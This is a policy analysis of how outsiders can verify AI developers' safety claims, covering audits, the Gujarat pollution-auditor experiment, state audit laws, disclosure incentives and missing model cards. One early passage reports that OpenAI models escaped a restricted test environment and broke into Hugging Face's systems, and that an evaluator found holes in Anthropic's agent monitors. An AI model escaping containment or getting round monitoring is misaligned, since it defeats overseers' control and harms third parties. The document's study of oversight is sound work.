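An outsider with public access can sometimes prove that a lab's safety claim is false, but can rarely prove that one is true. If a lab says its released model can't explain how to make a pathogen, an outsider can refute the claim by getting the model to do so. A failed attempt doesn't confirm the claim, because a different attempt might succeed.

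### What outside evaluators have been able to confirm

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). This information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more auditing. But a similar concern prompted the 2025 comparison of model reports with the STREAM checklist.

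Evaluators who get special access usually test a model remotely, often before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent attempts to go further by placing outsiders inside a company. In one, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

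The second inquiry, in July and August 2026, followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

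Being on site is therefore not enough to verify a report. Without the model, the investigators couldn't rerun what it had done, and without direct access to the infrastructure data, they would have struggled to establish whether the records they received were complete. The Anthropic exercise went better partly because its aim was easier. An evaluator can show that a monitoring system has a hole by finding just one, but confirming that a report omits nothing important requires looking everywhere an omission could be.

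### Rechecking pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make paid checkers honest comes from a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

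The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to do properly, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

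- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
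- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, which showed that its auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59% did. They usually gave dirty plants a reading just below the limit rather than a very low one. Of their particle readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

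The new system cut the rate at which auditors falsely reported readings as within the limit from 29% to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms. But some false reporting remained. Particle readings just below the limit were still more common in the audits (39%) than in the repeat readings (14%).

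Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system, mostly because they polluted water less. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator usually reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

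The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped on their own. That evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize the bonuses separately.

Under the new system, rechecking auditors made false reports rarer but had no clear effect on whether plants filed an audit. In each group, 64% to 74% of plants filed one each year, although the regulator could close a plant for not filing. Some of the plants that didn't file had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them.

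### How far the result carries over to AI

AI developers that hire their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest that existed in Gujarat, because an evaluator who delivers bad news may not get the next contract. The experiment suggests that fixing this can be cheap. The gap in pay between the most and least accurate auditors was 17,500 rupees ($350) per audit, far less than a plant could lose if the regulator shut it down. An auditor gains much less from a false report than the client does, so a much smaller penalty may be enough to keep the auditor honest. This doesn't hold if the auditor takes bribes, since a lab that stands to save $20 million could afford a large one.

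Rechecks could work for AI as well. If a system card reports 40 evaluations, a second team could repeat 8 of them, chosen at random after publication. The team would have a 20% chance of rechecking a single false score, and about a 50% chance of rechecking at least one if there were three. In one respect, rechecking a model is easier than rechecking a plant in Gujarat, because a plant's emissions change from day to day while a stored model stays the same.

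But Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants, in the same places, with the same equipment. Two teams evaluating the same AI model can honestly reach different results because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. If the law paid evaluators for agreeing with a recheck, it might reward them for using the same mediocre methods. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would make more sense for steps with a fairly clear right answer, such as regrading transcripts or counting runs. For drawing out abilities, it might be better to reward evaluators who find one that another team missed.

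The shortage of qualified auditors is another obstacle. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment, while few organizations can test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues call expanding the supply of auditors quickly without lowering quality one of the most urgent challenges. Random assignment does little good if only two evaluators are qualified and one of them already works for the developer.

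Of the experiment's results, the fall in pollution is the least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat had legal pollution limits and a regulator that acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants in the study. SB 53 sets no comparable limit on how dangerous a model may be.

The pattern of cheating is also a reason for caution about the theory. If audits simply become more likely the safer a model looks, a dishonest developer may report a score just below the threshold, as Gujarat's auditors did. A regulator should therefore look more closely at reports of 0.78 or 0.79 where 0.80 would have triggered safeguards, even though most of these may be honest.

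### The yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit starting in 2028. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must be competent to do the work, which includes having access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the results.

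| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer, whatever the result |
| Do others repeat the auditor's work? | Rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | The audit rules don't require it |

The ban on paying for a favourable result is useful, but it doesn't solve the larger problem that a developer who dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year, and auditors know it. Gujarat's old system at least stopped a plant from keeping the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, while the Illinois audit rules have no such limit.

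The access rules are stronger: the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for details of a pathogen test, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of transcripts with computing logs.

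The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the framework, the transparency report and the ban on materially false or misleading statements. An auditor who discovers that the developer denied a bad biology result should report it. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls (its own procedures for following the rules) in detail, but doesn't have to repeat any tests. A cautious auditor could probably meet these requirements by confirming that the developer has a sensible procedure for reporting test results, without finding out whether anyone had bypassed it. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in another section.

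The lead auditor must sign the report, so a named person's reputation depends on it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can ask to see the report, but their copy may also be redacted. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and five years afterwards, so investigators can still demand it if they later suspect a lie.

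### Levels of assurance

Readers can learn little from the word "audit" about how thorough a check was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The paper recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. At the second level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company. The paper proposes this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

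An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. According to the paper, the third and fourth levels were neither technically nor organizationally feasible as of January 2026. If that is still true, nobody can buy the perfect check assumed in the table of penalties. An audit can make deception harder and riskier, but a determined lab might still get away with it, so the penalty has to be larger.

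The Illinois rules on access could support an audit at the second level, though they don't clearly require one. The paper also recommends measures that the Illinois audit rules leave out, including standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor and a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation. American accounting has had such a body since 2002. The paper urges exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

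### Assessors inside the lab

A developer can release several AI models between yearly audits. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments instead, in which outsiders would work on the company's premises with access like that of employees who do similar risk assessments. These assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

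At the fictional lab, the main advantage of embedded assessors would be that they could come across the bad result during ordinary work, perhaps in the meeting where the testers discuss it. A yearly auditor has to know what to ask for, which is difficult when a fact has been withheld and nothing seems to be missing.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such assessors, but the commitments are voluntary, so a company could narrow the assessors' access just when it had something to hide. The recommendations also focus on how companies monitor and control the AI they use internally, and on whether models are trying to deceive people. A lab could accept all of them and still exclude its biology tests from the assessments, although Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to cover other areas over time.

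Companies also have some legitimate worries about embedded assessors, who will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and take up employees' time. The paper suggests supervising the assessors, limiting what they can take offsite and making them wait before joining a competitor. None of these problems is new, since inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

### California's proposals

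California has begun to regulate AI auditors, though SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that these organizations can assess AI systems and models. The other bill requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out certain audits of compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would set its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

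The ASSURE Act, introduced in December 2026, would go much further. The state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. In an emergency, the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to disclose information about an incident.

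Bauer-Kahan argues that SB 53 leaves too much to the companies' goodwill. It is unclear whether the law required anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face, and much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from voluntary reports. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who strongly supports the bill but expects its technical problems to be fixed, writes in *RTFB* that the state's attorney general is co-sponsoring it. He notes that it would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. More developers would then have to report, giving officials more reports to check, but only the biggest spenders would get evaluators.

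The bill would take the choice of evaluator away from the company, as the Gujarat reform did and the Illinois law does not. A lab then couldn't pick a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. State assignment doesn't by itself provide the other three parts of the Gujarat reform, so legislators would still need to decide who pays the evaluators, who repeats a sample of their work and whether accuracy affects their pay.

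Rechecks may matter even more for embedded evaluators than for visiting auditors, because people who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their view of what counts as a serious problem. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. In their own study, however, the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed, though those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

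## Why a developer may prefer to say nothing

Audits and penalties for false statements both apply to what a developer has said, so both give it a reason to say less. According to an old argument in economics, this shouldn't matter, because readers will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each developed a version of this argument. If it held for AI developers, legislators could penalize false statements without also penalizing silence.

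### When silence punishes itself

Suppose five labs have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each lab knows its own score. Customers know the five scores but not which lab has which, and they will pay $1 million for every point they expect a model to have. A lab can publish its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If every lab is silent, customers expect a score of 50 and pay each lab $50 million. The two safest labs would earn more by publishing, so they do. The remaining three labs have an average score of 30, so customers now pay them less, and the best of the three has a reason to publish too.

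| Scores of the silent labs | What customers pay a silent lab | Labs that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | $50 million | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | $30 million | 50 |
| 30, 10 | $20 million | 30 |
| 10 | $10 million | None |

Economists call this unravelling. Each lab can work out in advance where the steps lead, so the labs don't have to go through them one at a time. Customers know the worst lab's score even if it stays silent.

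The argument depends on a rule against lying. Customers believe a lab that publishes a score of 90 only if they trust that a lab scoring 10 wouldn't dare claim 90. But the argument doesn't require a penalty for silence, so it is the best theoretical case for punishing only false statements.

### What keeps bad results hidden

Unravelling can stop early if publishing is expensive, as Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose a safety report costs each lab $15 million, mostly because it helps rivals copy the lab's methods. The labs with 90, 70 and 50 points still publish. The lab with 30 points would keep $15 million of the $30 million it collected by publishing, but customers pay a silent lab $20 million, so it stays silent. Customers then can't tell it from the lab with 10 points.

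A law can reduce this disadvantage by letting developers give officials details that rivals never see. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that progress in estimating AI risks will depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure".

Unravelling also stops early if readers don't know whether a lab has anything to disclose, as Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose publishing is free again, but there are ten labs, two at each score, and only one lab in each pair has tested its model. The five untested labs have nothing to publish, and their models have an average score of 50. The tested labs with 30 and 10 points can stay silent and pass as untested. Customers then expect a score of about 41 from each of the seven silent labs, so the tested lab with 10 points collects about $41 million for a model worth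 $10 million.

Dye's assumption fits AI safety well, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run.

Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, while receivers earned more when it was accurate. If unravelling worked, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

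Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, and guessed too high. Senders who expected higher guesses withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports are usually in the same position, since they seldom find out what a developer left out and so have little chance to learn what its silence means. A column about voluntary disclosure on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand such silence.

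It can also be wrong to assume the worst when a developer says nothing. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to publish their rankings, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them. The post is about speakers who are unsure what their audience wants. An AI developer with a high score on a hacking test has this problem, because the score might alarm officials and impress customers who want a capable model. The developer might therefore publish no score, even if it has good safeguards.

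### The penalty that an honest lab expects

A heavy penalty for false statements also raises the expected cost of publishing an honest report, because courts and regulators make mistakes. Even if the fictional lab reports everything truthfully, a second team with better prompts might later get a much higher score, or a regulator might read "no significant uplift" differently from the statistician who wrote it. If the lab thinks its honest report has a 2% chance of being wrongly penalized as false, a $200 million penalty adds an expected cost of $4 million. If publishing nothing costs only $1 million, the lab will choose not to publish.

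Let *h* be the chance that an honest lab pays the penalty for a false report, *F* the size of that penalty, *C* the other costs of publishing, and *S* the expected cost of silence, including any lost customers as well as any fine. A lab that cares only about money publishes an honest report if

*hF* + *C* < *S*.

A developer has a financial reason to say nothing unless silence would cost it more than honest disclosure. Suppose an honest disclosure has a 2% chance of containing an error, the penalty for an error is $200 million, and there are no other costs. The expected penalty for disclosing is then $4 million, so silence must cost more than that.

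The condition also shows how a penalty for lying can be too high. In the table, publishing nothing always costs $1 million, and regulators penalize one lie in ten and one honest report in fifty. The dishonest lab has a bad result that it won't report truthfully.

| Penalty for a false report | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a lie | What the honest lab does | What the dishonest lab does |
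|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | Publishes the truth | Lies |
| $30 million | $600,000 | $3 million | Publishes the truth | Publishes nothing |
| $200 million | $4 million | $20 million | Publishes nothing | Publishes nothing |

If the penalty for a false report is $30 million, only labs with something to hide skip the report, so an official can treat a missing one as a warning. At $200 million, honest labs skip it too, and the official can't learn anything about a lab from a missing report. With these numbers, the useful penalties are between $10 million and $50 million. This range exists only because regulators are more likely to penalize a liar than an honest lab. If they penalized one honest report in ten, any penalty that deterred liars from reporting would deter honest labs too.

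A legislature that wants to stop the dishonest lab from hiding its result, whether by lying or by saying nothing, has to raise both penalties. With a $20 million gain at stake, it needs a $200 million penalty for lying and a $20 million penalty for a missing report. The honest lab then publishes, because it faces an expected penalty of $4 million if it reports and $20 million if it doesn't.

Some fear of being penalized for honest errors is useful, because it gives a developer a reason to check its work. If the penalty were $200 million, a developer that cut its chance of an error from 2% to 0.5% by spending $1 million on checks would save $3 million in expected penalties.

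It is harder to stop a lab from publishing a report with very little in it. Suppose a full report makes 50 claims, and each has a 0.04% chance of leading to a wrongful penalty, which together produce roughly the 2% risk. If the lab drops 40 of them, its expected penalty falls from about $4 million to about $800,000, and a penalty for missing reports doesn't apply because the lab still published one. The law has to specify which facts the report must contain and penalize a lab that leaves one out. If regulators find only one withheld fact in ten, that penalty must exceed $40 million for the expected penalty for leaving out the facts to be higher than the $4 million expected penalty for a full report.

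### Penalties for silence that reduce disclosure

Penalizing silence can discourage disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who sometimes knows what an asset is worth. If the seller withholds an estimate and the buyer later finds out, the seller owes damages equal to a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. Dye found that raising either the multiple or the chance of discovery makes the seller disclose less often.

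The working-paper version, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), explains why. If *q* is the chance of discovery and *β* the damages multiple, a seller who withholds bad news gains the overpayment and expects to lose *qβ* times that amount. Withholding bad news is therefore still profitable while *qβ* is less than 1. The damages also make buyers willing to pay a silent seller more, because they may get some money back, and the higher price leads more sellers to stay silent.

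In the example with ten labs, suppose customers have a 10% chance of discovering a withheld score and would then receive damages of nine times their overpayment. The prospect of damages raises the price they pay a silent lab from about $41 million to about $49 million. A tested lab with a model worth $45 million, which would publish its score if there were no damages, now gains by hiding it.

This result is a weaker objection to fines than it may seem. It depends on the money going to the buyers, whereas a civil penalty goes to the government and gives customers no reason to pay a silent lab more. It also requires *qβ* to be below 1, because withholding bad news is no longer profitable once the expected damages exceed the overpayment. Even below that level, a seller in Dye's model who has an estimate discloses it at least half the time. The paper does give legislators a reason to be careful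 about relying on customers' lawsuits to punish silence, particularly if the withholding is unlikely to be discovered.

Penalties can also make silence look like good news. In Marinovic and Varas's *No news is good news* (2016), companies announce bad news early because withholding it risks a lawsuit, so investors come to see silence as a mildly favourable sign. A manager whose company is only moderately undervalued then says nothing, to save the cost of an announcement. Investors miss some good news as a result, but this matters less for officials who read safety reports, since they mainly need the bad news.

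### How companies respond to the threat of lawsuits

Studies of American companies have found mixed evidence on whether liability discourages disclosure. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk examined 827 class-action lawsuits brought against companies over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after being sued, and the researchers found no sign that they improved what they did disclose. The companies seem to have learned to avoid statements for which someone could later hold them accountable. But companies that have just been sued often have other problems too, and may have less they want to disclose as a result.

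In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forecasts, a rule that protects a company from penalty for a forecast that turns out to be wrong if certain conditions are met, such as including meaningful warnings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, studied about 500 computer and drug companies. In the year after the change, more of them issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the increase was larger among companies with a higher risk of lawsuits. This fits the idea that liability had been keeping them quiet.

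Houston and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found the reverse. They compared companies affected by three legal changes with companies that weren't. The affected companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of lawsuits fell and more when it rose. The change was mainly in forecasts of bad news.

These findings may be less contradictory than they look. The 1995 safe harbour specifically made speaking safer, and companies spoke more. The changes that Houston and colleagues studied affected lawsuits more generally, including those against companies that had kept bad news to themselves. Making those lawsuits harder also made silence safer, and companies released less bad news. Both results fit the condition that disclosure depends on the risk of speaking compared with the risk of silence.

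The securities evidence is indirect. It concerns forecasts, which are voluntary and about the future, whereas a dangerous-capability result is a fact that a developer already has and may have a duty to report. No comparable study shows how AI developers respond to liability. Still, the securities evidence gives legislators a reason to consider liability for speaking and liability for silence separately, since the two seem to push companies in opposite directions.

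### Missing results from clinical trials

A penalty for silence does little if nobody imposes it, and American clinical trials are an example. A 2007 law requires sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to register each trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to post the results there within a year of completion. A sponsor that failed to correct a violation after receiving a notice originally faced a maximum penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year.

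DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and had done so on time for 41%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The government had not yet fined anyone.

Sponsors had to register their trials beforehand, so anyone could identify and count the missing results from public records. Visibility alone therefore doesn't make a penalty certain. If regulators notice every missing safety report but penalize only one in a hundred, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $10,000, and the honest lab in the earlier example has even less reason to publish.

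The Food and Drug Administration became somewhat more active afterwards. In April 2021 it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, which then submitted its results and avoided a fine. By then the agency had also sent preliminary warnings to dozens of sponsors, most of whom complied. A letter takes little effort, so an official with a list of missing documents should probably start with one. But a letter works better if the recipient believes a fine will follow. A developer that stands to save $20 million by staying silent is also likely to be harder to persuade than a sponsor that is behind on its paperwork.

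### Late and absent model cards

Before California's law took effect in 2026, an AI developer that published no model card usually risked little except criticism. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the U.S. government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Google published the documents later. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers scrutinized the delay, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

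The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

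The fall is partly due to changes in the index. In 2025 its researchers changed the indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But companies also cooperated less. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, which was among the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

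The pattern of scores suggests that unravelling works only partly in this market. Five large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they buy and are quicker to distrust a supplier that won't answer.

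The index covers much more than safety, including training data and energy use. Developers tended to do better on disclosing evaluations than on these topics, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Counts of safety disclosures alone can be far lower. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch. For 813, they found no safety disclosure at all. As in Dye's 1985 argument, a reader can't tell which of the 813 have unpublished results, because the companies may have run tests privately.

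AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks using tools, have similar disclosure gaps. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents in one index had their own system card. Many agents run on a model that already has a card, but the index's lead author, Leon Staufer, points out that some safety-critical behaviour comes from the agent's tools and memory, not just the model.

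Developers also change models after release, so a careful model card may describe a model that people no longer use. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on whether they tell users about such changes. The average score was 44% of the available points, and OpenAI had the highest, at 62%.

Developers sometimes fail to publish a document for practical rather than strategic reasons. Engineers, safety staff and communications staff may each hold part of the information, and assembling it before a hurried launch takes work nobody has planned for. A deadline and a credible fine would help in either case.

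Some evidence suggests that legal duties do get developers to publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reports that by September 2026 most new frontier models came with some combination of test results, system cards and technical reports. It argues that readers struggle to compare the results because developers run different tests, or the same tests under different conditions.

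Developers don't always publish what the law requires, however. The European Union requires them to publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model. On the day enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 20 summaries that it expected but could not find. These summaries cover training data, not safety tests, but their absence shows that a developer may wait to see whether anyone enforces a requirement.

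### Does California's ban reward saying less?

After California passed SB 53, some people online complained that its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would make developers talk about the subject less. A company's lawyers might tell its staff to avoid it in interviews and blog posts, where disclosure is voluntary. The usual reply is that the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and that a developer must still publish its framework and transparency report.

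The reply works fairly well for the compulsory documents. A cap too low to deter lying is also unlikely to deter an honest developer from publishing. Under the law's $1 million cap, a 2% chance of a wrongful penalty has an expected cost of $20,000, while publishing no report could cost up to $1 million. If the good-faith exception cut the chance of a wrongful penalty to 0.1%, the expected cost would fall to $1,000. An honest developer that expects California to enforce the law therefore has good reason to publish.

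The complaint is stronger for voluntary statements. A researcher who declines an interview about biological weapons risks no fine, so even a small expected penalty is a reason to decline. The exception for reasonable statements weakens this deterrent but doesn't remove it, because a developer may still have to pay lawyers to show that the exception applies. The public could lose candid remarks that no required document would contain, such as a safety researcher's doubts about the quality of the company's tests.

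The exception also gives a dishonest lab a defence, since the lab can claim that it sincerely believed its model was safe. If this defence cut the chance of penalizing a lie from 10% to 8%, the penalty needed to cancel a $20 million gain would rise from $200 million to $250 million. The exception is probably still worthwhile if it also cuts an honest lab's risk of being penalized from 2% to 0.1%, because the expected cost of an honest report would then fall from $4 million to $250,000, even with the higher penalty.

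A broad exception can't fix thin reports, because a developer can still reduce its remaining risk by making the required summaries shorter and vaguer.

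## Why a developer may prefer not to test

If the fictional lab never runs the biology evaluation, it has no bad result to deny or leave out. Penalties for false statements and withheld facts mostly depend on what a developer knows, and a developer has a good deal of control over that.

### Models in which companies choose what to learn

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will decline to test its product only if the law requires it to disclose the results. Testing is free in their model. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality because any seller could have tested, so the seller does better to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller that says nothing hasn't tested, so they have no reason to think its product is worse than average.

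Less testing isn't always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that can raise the value of what is being sold from foreknowledge, which only tells people sooner what they would have learned anyway. He found that sellers who are allowed to hide bad results spend too much on acquiring information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. A dangerous-capability evaluation provides more than foreknowledge, though, because a developer that learns of a danger can add safeguards before release.

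Shavell's conclusion also depends on the seller and buyer knowing equally little at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. They imagine a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to find out. If owners must disclose what a surveyor finds, those with the strongest suspicions don't hire one, because without a survey buyers can't tell their houses from better ones. Yet a survey would be most useful for these houses, because someone could then repair the foundations. AI developers are often in the homeowner's position, because they have seen how earlier models scored and have watched the new one improve during training.

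Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better for society. Companies in their model test more when disclosure is voluntary, partly because they can hide a bad result and partly because customers suspect an untested company of hiding one. A duty to disclose gives customers everything the companies know, but the companies learn less because they test less. Either rule can be better. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra good news that companies find and publish is worth more than the bad news they hide plus the cost of the extra tests.

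A duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing. That is an argument for regulating testing as well as disclosure. It is a weaker argument against compulsory safety reports, since officials mainly need the bad news. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control what companies find out.

### Whether to run a $1 million evaluation

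Suppose the biology evaluation costs the lab $1 million and has a 10% chance of a bad result. Reporting a bad result would still cost $20 million in delay. A good result would reassure customers and bring in $2 million of extra profit.

With no duty to disclose, the lab expects to gain $1.8 million from good results and can hide a bad one, so testing earns it $800,000 on average. With a duty it can't evade, the lab also faces a 10% chance of losing $20 million. Testing would then lose it $1.2 million on average, so it doesn't test. The public loses a 90% chance of seeing a good result and gains nothing, because if the model is dangerous, not even the lab finds out.

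Now suppose that the lab can break the duty, and that regulators catch one hidden result in ten.

| Penalty for hiding a bad result | Expected penalty if the result is bad | Average gain or loss from testing | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $790,000 gain | Tests, and hides a bad result |
| $50 million | $5 million | $300,000 gain | Tests, and hides a bad result |
| $100 million | $10 million | $200,000 loss | Doesn't test |
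| $200 million | $20 million | $1.2 million loss | Doesn't test |

The lab stops testing once the penalty for hiding results passes $80 million, but it takes a $200 million penalty to make the lab report honestly. However large it is, this penalty alone can't get the lab to both run the test and report a bad result. Regulators can achieve both by adding a separate penalty for skipping the test. If they always noticed a skipped test, that penalty would have to exceed $1.2 million, alongside the $200 million for hiding the result.

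Bar-Gill and Porat's problem with the suspicious homeowner also arises with these numbers. If the lab can't evade the duty, it tests only when it puts the chance of a bad result below about 4.5%. A lab that thinks its model has a 50% chance of being dangerous would lose $10 million on average by running the evaluation.

### Chemicals that nobody tested

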